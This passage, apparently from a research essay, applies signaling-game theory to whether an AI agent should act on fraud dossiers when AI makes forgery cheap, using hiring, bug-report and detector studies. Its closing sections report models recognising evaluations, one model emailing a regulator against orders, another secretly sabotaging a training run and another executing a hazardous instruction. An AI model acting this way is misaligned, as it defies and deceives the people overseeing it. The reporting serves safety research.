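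Partial pooling also relies on forgers giving up when their chances are poor. Evaluators don't give up, because they learn something whether or not the agent acts. If more than a quarter of the forgers are evaluators who always send their staged dossiers, those dossiers alone keep the posterior below 0.8. An agent that can't recognize tests, and counts the full loss of 16 for each one, should then ignore every dossier, so honest reporters would have no reason to write any.

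### When honest reporters stay out

So far, honest reporters have found it worthwhile to send a dossier that the agent will probably ignore. An honest reporter can expect r × BG − cG from sending it. Since r is cF/BF, this is at least zero only when

cG/BG ≤ cF/BF

This is the same ratio condition that any separating signal must satisfy. The handwritten dossier meets it in the running example but would fail it if the honest reporter's stake were 3 and the forger's were 30. Forgers would then keep sending dossiers until the agent acted on only 1 in 30, and an honest reporter would give up 1 for an expected benefit of 0.1.

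It also fails if forgers use AI and honest reporters don't. At a response rate of 1 in 60, an honest reporter with 10 at stake can justify at most 0.17 units of effort, and writing by hand takes 1. Forgers who use AI tools could therefore make reporting not worth the effort for an employee who distrusts those tools or whose employer blocks them.

If honest reporters stay out, every dossier that arrives is a forgery. The agent ignores them all, so forgers stop writing them too. If the prior is below the threshold, this is the only stable outcome.

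### Choosing between the equilibria

In the running example, the model allows both an agent that ignores every dossier and one that acts on 1 in 6. Economists have tried to narrow down the predictions in such cases by asking what the receiver should believe about a signal that nobody was expected to send. Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, proposed several restrictions on those beliefs.

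The best known is the intuitive criterion, under which the receiver rules out any sender who could not gain from the unexpected signal however the receiver interpreted it. Rasmusen applies it to the first version of his job market, in which education can separate the workers. If nobody gets an education, employers pay everyone the average output, 3.75. A less able worker would have to spend 4 on education, so even if employers took him for able and paid him 5.5, he would be left with 1.5, less than he gets without it. Employers should therefore conclude that any educated worker is able and pay him 5.5. An able worker, whose education costs much less, would then net about 4 by getting one. Because that is more than 3.75, he would do so, and the pooling equilibrium fails.

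The same argument applies to the traced payments of the previous section, which cost an honest reporter 0.5 each and a forger 2. Suppose the agent ignores all evidence, so nobody sends any, but then four traced payments arrive. A forger would have spent 8 on them to win a prize of 6. The agent should therefore conclude that they are genuine, so an honest reporter can convince it by sending them.

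A written dossier fails this test. It costs a forger 1 to produce, and the forger would gain 5 if the agent believed it, so the agent can't rule out a forger.

Under a stricter test called D1, in the version that Kreps and Sobel (1994) give in their survey *Signalling*, the receiver rules out a sender if every response that would tempt that sender would tempt another kind of sender even more. An honest reporter would send a dossier if the agent acted with a probability above 1/10, while a forger would need more than 1/6. The agent should therefore attribute an unexpected dossier to an honest reporter and act on it, so ignoring every dossier is no longer an equilibrium. D1 favors the honest reporter, even though the dossier costs both the same, because the honest reporter has more to gain. If both stood to gain 6, they would need the same chance of success, and D1 could not distinguish them.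 If the forger had more to gain, the agent would attribute the dossier to the forger and have a reason to keep ignoring dossiers.

D1 would also rule out partial pooling if reporters could send costlier dossiers. Suppose the agent acts on 1 in 6 of the usual dossiers, and someone sends a longer one that would cost any sender 2. An honest reporter would prefer to send it if the agent acted on more than 27% of such dossiers, while a forger would need more than 33%, so the agent should again attribute it to an honest reporter. The same reasoning favors ever longer dossiers until they cost 6, when forgers drop out, or until reporters reach the costliest dossier available. Kreps and Sobel describe a similar result in a standard model of trade, where pooling can survive the intuitive criterion only at the highest possible signal. For text written with AI help, even the highest signal may have a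 very low cost, because adding fifty pages takes almost no effort.

These tests rest on debatable assumptions. Kreps and Sobel note critics' objection that the tests treat each sender's payoff in the suspect equilibrium as secure, even while arguing that the equilibrium can't last. Rasmusen shows how a small change to the model can preserve pooling. In one variant of his job market, one worker in a thousand gets a free education regardless of ability. Employers then have good reason to think an educated worker is equally likely to have high or low ability, so they pay him no extra. An accounts agent might likewise receive a few dossiers that were forwarded by mistake and are no evidence of the sender's honesty.

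Models of learning also give less reassuring results than the tests do. Wagner simulated large populations of workers and employers who either imitate whoever is doing well or switch to the best reply to current behavior. Even where full separation was possible, many starting points led to pooling. In a game that allowed pooling, partial pooling and separation, partial pooling attracted more starting points than separation at every cost he tried. Kane and Zollman found a similar pattern for chicks and parents. Across 1,000 random versions of each game, with 1,000 starting populations for each version, partial pooling evolved more often than fully honest costly signaling.

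Partial pooling did best in their simulations when the signal's cost was low, but not extremely low. As the cost approaches zero, the hybrid equilibrium moves toward the one in which the parent never responds, and populations find it harder to reach. If AI agents and the people who write to them adapted in a similar way, the agents would be more likely to end up ignoring a dossier that costs 0.1 than one that costs 1. The simulations also suggest that behavior may never settle. Under imitation, populations near the hybrid equilibrium circle around it forever. An agent in such a cycle would alternate between trusting periods, when forgery rises, and suspicious periods, when it falls.

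*Communication without common interest* (2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which people still conveyed some information even though their signals cost too little to align the interests of senders and receivers.

### When free messages can inform

If a dossier cost nothing, the refinements would not help. The agent could interpret any unexpected message as it would one that people already send, and no message would cost a sender less than another. The dossier's credibility would then depend on how closely the sender's goals match the agent's.

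Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much free messages can convey when interests partly agree. In the simplest version of their model, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, which could be the severity of a fraud, and a receiver decides how strongly to respond. Both want a stronger response to a worse fraud, but the sender always wants a stronger response than the receiver does, by a fixed amount. If the receiver believed exact figures, the sender would inflate them. Crawford and Sobel showed that in any equilibrium the sender in effect reports only a range in which the number lies. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum*, corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.

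*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the model as a benchmark for the honesty of language models that give advice, calculates the ranges. With b = 0.12, the sender can convey only whether the fraud is minor, below 0.26, or serious, above it. The receiver responds with 0.13 or 0.63, the middle of the range. A sender who knows the severity is exactly 0.26 would like a response of 0.38, which is equally far from both, and so has no preference between the messages. Senders prefer to call any worse fraud serious and any milder one minor. With b = 0.04 there can be four ranges, and with b = 0.01 there can be seven. With two ranges, the boundary lies at 0.5 − 2b, so when b reaches 0.25 the lower range disappears and free messages convey nothing.

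This sender is like an honest employee who wants the agent to react somewhat more strongly than it should. The agent could learn something from the employee's free messages, though only roughly. But a forger's interests are directly opposed to the agent's.

This opposition makes free messages useless in the accounts example. Suppose one message made the agent more likely to intervene than another. Honest reporters and forgers both want the intervention, so they would all send that message and nobody would send the other. Every message in use must therefore get the same response. The agent's posteriors after the messages must average to the prior of 0.5, so at least one message leaves the probability of fraud at 0.5 or lower. The agent ignores that message, so it must ignore all the others too.

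The argument would fail if honest reporters and forgers wanted different interventions. An employee who mainly wants a fraud stopped might be content with a quiet check of the ledger, but that check would not help a rival who wants the finance chief suspended. People's requests could then reveal whether they are honest, even if asking takes no effort and carries no risk.

A cost of 0.1 produces nearly the same outcome as free messages. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, proved a general result of this kind for Crawford and Sobel's model. He let senders back up their messages by throwing money away, which costs every sender the same. As the maximum amount they can throw away shrinks to zero, the equilibria approach those of free messages.

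### Is pooling the default for text?

A false dossier takes no more effort to write than a true one, so one could conclude that text alone can never persuade a careful agent. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents that advertise their skills to one another. In its model, advertisements are free and nobody checks them, so strong and weak agents make the same claims and customers treat them all as average. Screening separates the strong agents from the weak ones again if an agent loses more than it gains by keeping up a false claim.

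For written evidence of wrongdoing, the conclusion assumes that honest reporters and forgers face the same low cost and that the prior is below the agent's threshold. Even then it is slightly too strong, because partial pooling may be possible and the agent may act on a few dossiers. But the agent gains nothing on average from doing so, and it acts on very few when AI has made dossiers easy to produce.

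If the prior is above the threshold, the agent still can't tell from the dossiers who is honest, but it acts on all of them. The change at the threshold is abrupt. At a prior of 0.81, an honest reporter with a handwritten dossier can count on an intervention and nets 9. At 0.79, the agent acts on at most 1 dossier in 6, and the honest reporter nets 0.67 or less. An agent whose inbox is open only to a few trusted colleagues might reasonably act on a plain written report that an agent with a public address should ignore. This advantage might not last, because once people learn that the trusting agent acts on everything, some who had never considered forgery may try it, which would lower the prior.

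A signal can remain credible even when a forger can copy it. If it costs the forger and the honest reporter the same, it fails only when that cost is less than what the forger stands to gain. Lying costs can also make a forged dossier costlier than a genuine one, even when both take the same effort to write. And some true accounts may be easier to write than convincing false ones, since the honest reporter only has to describe what happened. AI tools reduce this last advantage in particular, and economists have measured a decline in how much written job applications reveal about applicants.

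Honest reporters may be unable to distinguish themselves from forgers even if they can produce reports at a lower cost. In Vaccari's model, able applicants can always produce a given application more cheaply than weaker ones, but pooling, where both submit applications of the same standard, can survive the D1 refinement. Weaker applicants gain more from AI help, so they start paying for it at a lower standard of application, while able applicants still write by hand. Beyond that standard, each further improvement costs an assisted weak applicant less than it costs an unassisted able one. A slightly better application therefore doesn't show that the applicant is able, and producing one good enough to stand out can cost an able applicant more than the recognition is worth. An honest employee who writes a careful report by hand could face the same problem when forgers have AI help.

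## What cheap machine writing did to written signals

Hiring provides the best measurements of what happens to a written signal once machines can produce it. On the website Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and freelancers bid for them with a price and a short written proposal. The platform records every proposal, click and hiring decision, and its data extend well before and well after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

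Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs. They had a language model score how well each proposal was tailored to its job, using nine questions worth up to two points each. Five questions, which counted double, were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post. The other four covered general qualities such as grammar and relevant experience. The final scale ran from 0 to 18. Workers who pasted nearly the same text into several applications scored zero on the five tailoring questions. To measure effort, they timed each worker from the first click on the job post to the submission of the proposal. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half.

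At that time, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by about $26, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. General writing quality had no clear effect. A given worker's proposals were more tailored when the worker spent longer on them, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers couldn't see how long anyone had spent, but the tailoring gave them a rough indication.

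After language models spread, the same improvement was worth only about $15. The change was larger than this figure suggests because scores had become more spread out. Per point of score, the effect on hiring fell by almost two thirds. Tailoring also stopped predicting five-star ratings, although effort still did. In April 2023 the platform introduced its own AI writing tool. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 before ChatGPT, and those that took longer to write scored lower.

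Oddly, employers still paid $15 for tailoring after it had stopped predicting good work. They may have been slow to adjust, or tailoring may still have correlated with some quality that ratings don't capture. In either case, people can keep rewarding a signal after it has lost most of its value as evidence.

### A simulated market without tailoring

The figures so far come from real applications, but they don't show which workers lost out, because nobody can observe ability directly. Galdin and Silbert therefore estimated a model of the market, using only data from before ChatGPT. In the model, as in Spence's, able workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal. They then simulated the same market with everything else unchanged, but with writing that took no effort, so that proposals carried no information.

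In the simulation, where the signal broke down completely, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures don't measure actual hiring after 2022, when employers still gave tailoring some weight.

The able workers suffered partly because employers had little other evidence of ability. Reputation, country and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability. Able workers also tended to have higher costs, so they did badly once employers chose mainly on price. Employers got weaker workers but paid 5% lower wages, which left them slightly better off overall.

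### What employers used instead

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied the same platform over eight months of 2023, around the launch of its writing tool. The tool produced a tailored proposal at one click, but only for workers on certain paid plans, and employers could not see who had used it. The researchers compared the change among workers who gained access with the change among those who didn't (a difference-in-differences comparison), which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month before the tool's launch, so the researchers had to assume that its effect had settled by then.

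The researchers measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a proposal shared with the job post. Access to the tool raised this measure by 0.16 standard deviations, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. Workers who had previously written generic proposals gained the most, so the gap between good and bad writers narrowed. Access also seemed to increase a worker's chance of a callback (a private chat with the employer) by 5.2%, but that result did not hold in the researchers' robustness checks.

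In a separate comparison of the whole market before and after the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. This comparison has no control group, so GPT-4 and other changes in 2023 could account for some of the fall. Still, the fall began in the first month and was larger among employers who had recently hired on the platform (51%) than among those who had not (29%).

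Proposals written without the tool also lost credibility. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% for these proposals, compared with 70% for those written with the tool. Some applicants who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead, but the most likely explanation is that employers began to discount everyone's tailoring. An AI agent could similarly discount an employee's report of a real fraud, even if the employee wrote it without help, because others could easily have generated the same pages.

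Employers relied more on work histories. The link between callbacks and the platform's reputation score, which summarizes a worker's past jobs and reviews, grew 22% stronger. Wages and the shares of jobs that led to interviews, hires and completed work did not noticeably change. The hiring result is compatible with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, in which the hiring rate barely fell and the harm lay in which workers got the jobs. Cui and colleagues had no measure of ability that would have let them detect such harm.

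### Why cheap imitation need not end in pooling

Proposals on Freelancer.com did not all become alike, and tailoring kept some of its influence on callbacks. Two theoretical papers from 2026 help explain why easy imitation might weaken a signal without destroying it, and what honest people might have to give up to preserve it.

The first is Vaccari's model of AI-assisted applications. As the previous section explained, pooling can survive in this model even though able applicants still write with less effort. That result depends on a membership fee, which weaker applicants find worth paying sooner because AI saves them more effort. If several companies sell the same tool, competition pushes the fee to zero and the price of use down to the cost of computing. Everyone who writes then uses AI from the first sentence. Able applicants keep a small advantage at every standard, so applications reveal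 ability again.

They may do so at a higher cost. The easier an application is to imitate, the better it has to be to prove anything, and the extra work can cost more than AI saves. The traced payments in the running example show why. The accounts agent has to ask for enough of them to cost the forger 6, the value of the forger's prize. The honest reporter's total cost is therefore 6 times the ratio of the honest reporter's cost per traced payment to the forger's.

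| | Honest reporter's cost per unit | Forger's cost per unit | Units needed | Honest reporter's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| AI makes both ten times cheaper | 0.05 | 0.2 | 30 | 1.5 |
| AI helps the forger more | 0.4 | 0.6 | 10 | 4 |
| AI helps only the honest reporter | 0.05 | 2 | 3 | 0.15 |

In the second row, AI cuts the cost of each unit by 90%, but the honest reporter saves nothing because the agent has to ask for ten times as many units. In the third row, each unit costs the honest reporter less than it did without AI, but proving the fraud costs almost three times as much. Honest reporters therefore benefit only if AI lowers their cost per unit by a larger proportion than it lowers the forger's.

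Vaccari also models a second signal that AI is less able to substitute for, such as a supervised work trial. Able applicants have a greater cost advantage in the trial than in writing, so their least costly way to prove themselves is to do as much of the trial as the employer can offer and make up any shortfall in writing. For an accusation, the counterpart might be a signed bank record. If the agent in the third row could also ask for such a record, at a cost of 0.4 to the honest reporter and 4 to the forger, the traced payments would only need to cost the forger another 2. The same payments would cost the honest reporter about 1.3, bringing the cost of the whole proof to about 1.7 instead of 4. If the second signal alone would cost an imitator as much as the prize is worth, it separates the two groups no matter what AI does to writing.

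A smaller amount of this harder evidence can end full pooling but still leave partial pooling. In one version of the model, raising the minimum capacity for trials even leaves the employer knowing less. Able applicants then need less AI writing, so the company selling it earns more by serving weaker applicants, who use it to pool with the able ones.

*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) goes further, with a model in which people can buy the signal outright. Young workers submit work that shows their ability, and an AI industry sells output that employers cannot distinguish from the workers' own. When workers can buy output but not sell it, the model always has an equilibrium in which employers still correctly infer every worker's ability.

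Suppose AI output costs p per unit. In equilibrium, a worker's later pay rises by exactly p for each extra unit submitted, so someone who buys output gains nothing by buying a little more or a little less. Each buyer can therefore submit the amount that employers associate with that buyer's true ability. When AI output is cheap, the least able workers buy everything they submit, and those in the middle do some of the work and buy the rest. The most able buy nothing, but they have to work harder than before to stand out because less able workers now submit more, unless AI output is very cheap.

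The model also has equilibria in which the least able workers pool, but Cetemen and Ozdenoren argue that a small difference in how workers of different ability use AI is enough to favor the separating equilibrium, even though it relies on indifference. They also show that as AI output gets ever cheaper, submissions grow without limit while total spending on them stays bounded. Effort falls to zero, and every worker ends up with no more than the least able gets, even though employers can still tell the workers apart.

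For the accounts agent, the counterpart is the pure expense described in an earlier section. If each machine-written page cost everybody 0.01, a 600-page dossier would cost 6. That would deter the forger, but an honest reporter with only 6 at stake would gain nothing by sending it.

Freelancer.com does not clearly fit either model. Average tailoring rose, which would fit both models if able workers were trying to stay ahead. But by 2024 tailoring no longer predicted good work, so the higher standard did not identify able workers.

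### Bug reports, true and false

A report that a piece of software has a security flaw is closer to an accusation than a cover letter is, because it alleges a specific fact that is either true or false. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs in billions of devices and applications. The project used to pay a bounty for reports of real vulnerabilities, which gave people a reason to send false ones.

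During 2025, curl received many AI-written vulnerability reports, and many of them were fabricated. Stenberg (2026) examines one in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The function it blamed did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugger session and processor register values shown as proof were made up. Every supporting detail was as easy to generate as the accusation. The project tried asking reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. curl ended its bug bounty at the start of February 2026.

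Then the reports improved. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share that were real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16%, at least as high as before AI. More of the remaining reports identified ordinary bugs. Almost all the reporters were using AI. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared, and that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months.

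Curl's bounty ended at about the same time that AI tools became better at finding real flaws. Ending the bounty removed the reward for a false report, which should deter forgers in any signaling model. We can't separate the two effects from curl's experience alone. But people from more than two dozen other software projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend, so better tools probably explain much of it.

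Honest reporters also gained a stronger signal. A reproducer is a piece of code or input that triggers the flaw, and a maintainer can run it to see whether the program fails. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of a report, and Stenberg says it is now "just a prompt or two". AI makes this easier for people who have found a real flaw, but it can't make a sound program crash on the maintainer's computer. This is close to the bottom row of the table, where AI helps only the honest reporter. The printed debugger session lacked this protection because nobody had to run it.

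Curl's maintainers still struggle, because somebody has to check every report. Stenberg estimates that this takes hours to days per issue. About ten new reports arrived each day in one week of October (Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week*, October 24, 2026). In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the project would move all but the most serious reports to a public forum, where outsiders could help assess them. The following month, an automated email from a scanning service run by Anthropic listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The service rated 44 of them as low severity and supplied reproducers.

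His slides quote an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000. An AI agent can read faster than a security engineer, but it would face a similar imbalance if it had to wait for a bank or an auditor to check a dossier. A large number of reports, even sincere ones, could then delay the one about a real fraud.

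Machine-written bug reports are also more reliable on facts than on what the facts mean. Stenberg finds that AI tools, like human reporters, are bad at judging whether a bug is a vulnerability and how severe it is. An employee who asks a language model to look through the accounts could have the same problem. The model may find real payments and add them up correctly, but wrongly conclude that they amount to embezzlement. By making accusations easier to write, language models could therefore lead to more honest but mistaken accusations as well as more forged ones.

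### From cover letters to accusations

None of this work measured tips to regulators or accusations of fraud, so applying it to the accounts agent takes some argument. A tailored proposal was informative because the same ability, or willingness to make an effort, helped a worker both write it and do the job. The largest difference is that a dossier is about whether something happened, and honesty doesn't make anyone a better writer. A clever rival may well write more persuasively than a clerk who has found a real theft.

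Good prose therefore had less value to lose as evidence of wrongdoing. In the running example, the handwritten dossier already took too little effort to deter forgers. AI may have weakened the evidence in consistent detail, which an honest reporter can copy from the files but a forger has to invent. Language models can do much of the inventing, as the fabricated debugger session suggests. The evidence from Freelancer.com doesn't show how much effort this saves a forger.

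Losing the signal hardly hurt employers in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, because they paid lower wages for the weaker workers they hired. The accounts agent has no such offset when it ignores real frauds or acts against innocent people.

Employers who had hired before discounted tailoring the most, perhaps because they knew from experience what proposals used to look like. An AI agent may lack that experience. It might even overrate polished writing if most of its training text dates from when polish took effort, though this is a guess that needs testing. But employers with no recent hires also cut the weight they gave to tailoring by more than a quarter. General knowledge about AI writing may have been enough for them, and developers can give an agent that knowledge in training.

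Galdin and Silbert argue that language models can destroy a signal that relied on the effort of writing when people write to persuade, but can improve what people send when they write to inform. An honest reporter does both. A warehouse worker might notice that deliveries don't match the invoices, but write poorly and not know what an auditor would need. With AI help, the worker could explain clearly which invoices to compare with which delivery notes. That helps if the agent can look up the documents, just as a reproducer is valuable to someone who can run it. If the agent has nothing to check the account against, a forger can use the same help to write an equally clear one.

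The employers replaced the written signal with work histories, which are harder to fake. This would not work well for an agent judging reports of wrongdoing, because few people who make them have a history of accurate reports. The agent could look at a person's general record at the company instead, but this would favor a rival with twenty unblemished years over a warehouse worker in her first month, and neither record would show whether the finance chief took the money.

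## Detecting staged cases from their content

Even when a dossier takes almost no effort to write, the accounts agent can check it for signs of forgery, such as an invoice number that doesn't fit the company's series. An imperfect check still helps, because anything that makes a forged dossier less likely to succeed lowers the forger's expected gain.

Suppose a detector flags a share β (beta) of staged dossiers and a share α (alpha) of genuine ones. These are its true-positive and false-positive rates. The detector could be a separate program or the agent's own judgment. If the agent acts on every unflagged dossier and ignores every flagged one, a forger pays cF for a 1 − β chance of gaining BF. Forgers therefore stay out only when

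β ≥ 1 − cF / BF

The share of forgeries the detector catches, β, has to be at least 0.83 for handwritten dossiers, which cost 1 each to produce, and at least 0.98 for machine-written ones, which cost 0.1. The detector can therefore miss at most one handwritten forgery in six, or one machine-written forgery in sixty.

The condition doesn't include α, because only honest reporters can trigger false alarms. If α is 0.1, an honest reporter with a machine-written dossier can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 = 8.9 instead of 9.9, and the agent ignores one real fraud in ten. Most honest reporters would still report if α were much higher. But a reporter whose evidence costs 9.6 to assemble, like the poorer reporters in the documentation example, would give up once α exceeded 0.04. A detector that only looked for signs of AI writing would have a high α, since honest reporters use AI too.

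### A signaling game with a detector

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) analyzes how a lie detector changes a signaling game. The sender is one of two types, 0 or 1, and sends a free message claiming to be 0 or 1. An alarm goes off with probability β if the message is false and α if it is true. The receiver sees the message and whether the alarm went off, then guesses the sender's type. If α and β are equal, the alarm is uninformative and the message is cheap talk. If β is 1 and α is 0, the sender cannot deceive the receiver.

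In this model, both types of sender want the receiver to guess wrong. The main example is a network defender who can make decoy computers look real, and real ones look like decoys, to confuse an attacker. Separation is impossible because a sender who revealed its type would always be worse off. But an honest reporter wants the agent to believe the truth, so these results apply to the accounts agent only by analogy.

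*Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017) compares the game with and without a detector. Without one, both types can pool on either message, however common each type is. A good detector can remove these pooling equilibria, depending on the mix of types. When nearly all senders are of one type, the receiver ignores both message and alarm and guesses that type, so both equilibria survive. As the mix becomes more even, first one equilibrium disappears and then the other. Once both are gone, the receiver believes any message that sets off no alarm, and whichever message everybody is sending, one type would gain by switching to the other. That leaves partial pooling. In the network example, with β at 0.9 and α at 0.3, this middle range runs from 19% to 67% decoys, and it widens as β − α grows.

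Senders' honesty also depends on the balance between β and α. Two detectors can have the same β − α of 0.6 if one catches 90% of lies and flags 30% of true messages, while the other catches 70% and flags 10%. If both kinds of wrong guess are equally bad for the receiver, then in the middle range senders tell the truth 75% of the time when facing the first detector and 25% when facing the second.

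This happens because partial pooling keeps the receiver undecided about some messages, as it kept the accounts agent's posterior at exactly 0.8. The first detector misses so few lies that the receiver can believe every unflagged message and is undecided only after an alarm. Lies set off this alarm three times as often as truths, so a flagged message is equally likely to be true or false only if truths are three times as common as lies. With the second detector, an alarm is strong evidence of a lie, and the receiver is undecided when there is no alarm. Truths get past this detector three times as often as lies, so lies must be three times as common as truths for an unflagged message to be equally likely to be either.

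Lying is this widespread only when senders always want to mislead. But a high true-positive rate also matters more in the accounts example, for the simpler reason that only β affects the forger's calculation.

### Deterring forgers and sorting dossiers

A detector too weak to deter forgers may still be good enough to tell their dossiers from genuine ones. The table uses the same 2,400 possible reporters, half of whom have genuine cases, and assumes machine-written dossiers and an α of 0.1.

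| Share of forgeries flagged (β) | Forged dossiers sent | Real frauds acted on | False accusations acted on | Agent's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 300 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 900 | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1,200 | 1,080 | 120 | 2,400 |
| 0.99 | about 30 | about 1,080 | fewer than 1 | about 4,315 |

At 0.7 the agent gains nothing. Forgers send more dossiers until an unflagged one is only 80% likely to be genuine, and the agent acts on 1 in 18 unflagged dossiers. At 0.9 every forger sends a dossier, but only 120 forgeries get past the detector, along with 1,080 genuine dossiers. An unflagged dossier is then 90% likely to be genuine, so the agent can act on every one. This kind of sorting works even against evaluators, who never give up.

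At 0.99, forgery nearly stops. It can't stop completely, because if nobody forged dossiers, every flag would be a false alarm and the agent would have reason to act on flagged dossiers too. If a developer could commit the agent to ignoring flagged dossiers, nobody would forge them and the agent would gain 4,320.

Forgers do better in the third row than with no detector. Each nets 0.5 on average instead of zero, because the agent now trusts whatever the detector lets through, and false accusations rise from 5 to 120. Pawlick and colleagues also found that a better detector sometimes benefits deceivers, though for a different reason. When decoys are rare, an attacker who can't recognize them attacks everything, but one with a good detector is more careful and leaves some real computers alone.

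In their numerical examples, receivers did best when the detector missed lies as often as it flagged truths. The accounts agent should flag more readily than that because false accusations do so much harm. Moving from the third row to a β of 0.95 and an α of 0.15 would raise its gain from 2,400 to 3,120, although the agent would ignore another 60 real frauds.

Sorting also depends on the share of reporters who have genuine cases. With α at 0.1, β must be at least about 0.78 if half of reporters have genuine cases, and at least 0.975 if only one in ten does.

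### How well models recognize tests

Researchers have measured in detail how well models do a related task, telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Needham and colleagues (2025) reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, but they used different transcripts and questions, both of which affect the scores.

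An AUROC of 0.89 would be too low for deterrence. If the scores for genuine and forged dossiers followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC would have to flag about 22% of genuine dossiers to catch 83% of forgeries, and about 65% to catch 98%.

Models are better at detecting a staged case when they can compare it with a real one, but an accounts agent with a single dossier has no genuine dossier to compare it with. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, gave models one simulated test and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the test about 98% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 99%.

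The researchers then spent more computing power on the simulation. At each step, an AI system drafted several versions of its next action, a copy of the tested model criticized them, and the most realistic version went into the test. The detection rates fell to 93% for Opus 4.8, 94% for GPT-5.5 and 74% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had started at 90%. A forger with access to the same model as the accounts agent could use it to refine fake evidence in the same way, and the extra computing would be part of cF.

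Making the simulations more realistic also made them less like the situation the researchers wanted to test. GPT-5.5 had sometimes emailed a regulator when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human. The more realistic simulations never combined those three conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns with the people it was working for instead. A forger who wants a drastic intervention may therefore have to choose between a believable story and one that provokes the agent.

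Models also mention their suspicions less often than these scores might suggest. In one scenario from Lynch and colleagues, a model could sabotage an AI training run it objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test, while models from other developers did so in at most 2 of 20. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, found such remarks in 19% of single-turn episodes with visible reasoning and 6% of longer ones. A model may still notice signs of a test without mentioning them. Anthropic reports that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguishes tests from real use.

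A model that notices a test may not act differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the training run in 7 of the 12 trials where it voiced suspicion and 4 of the 8 where it didn't. In *SayDo*, a model controlling a robot reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but still carried out the hazardous instruction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

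A model's view of whether a case is real can also change partway through a task. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra often described the same targets as real at one point and simulated at another. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 had wrongly taken real people for simulated ones, and that all the clearly invalid justifications they identified supported this mistaken conclusion.

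### Why a malicious forgery is harder to spot

An evaluator usually has to simulate a whole company, including its email, files and staff, while a rival only has to add a few fake pages to a real company's records. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) helps explain why this difference matters by separating two sources of suspicion: the environment, when tools or messages look artificial, and the task, because models rarely encounter such high stakes in ordinary use.

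Neither source helps much against the rival. The environment is real, so only the forged pages are artificial. The task is unusual, but it would be just as unusual if the finance chief had really stolen the money. An agent that grew suspicious whenever it saw evidence of a serious crime would flag genuine and staged cases alike. An agent could therefore score high at recognizing tests and still be unable to recognize forged evidence.

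Direct measurements of that ability are scarcer and less encouraging. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as damaged goods and receipts, and used six image generators to produce 1,200 imitations. Four AI models never mistook a real photograph for a fake, but they caught an average of only 5.9% of the imitations from the hardest generator. The 136 human participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, and did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators.

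For the hardest images, then, the models had an α of zero and a β of 0.059. Using them would not harm honest reporters, but it would lower the value of a forger's attempt only from 6 to about 5.6. Asking several models wouldn't have helped much, since they tended to make the same mistakes. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may catch more, but image generators are improving too.

How well a model detects fabricated text depends heavily on whether it has a reliable source to compare the text with. *MedFabric* (2026) tests whether models can find fabricated words in medical answers. Without the correct source passage, none of the four models in one comparison scored much above 60 out of 100, and all improved substantially with it. In a related test, models did worse with a wrong passage than with none. If a forger can plant a false ledger entry beside the dossier, the agent might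 therefore do worse by checking the ledger than by not checking it.

### When AI agents doubt the truth

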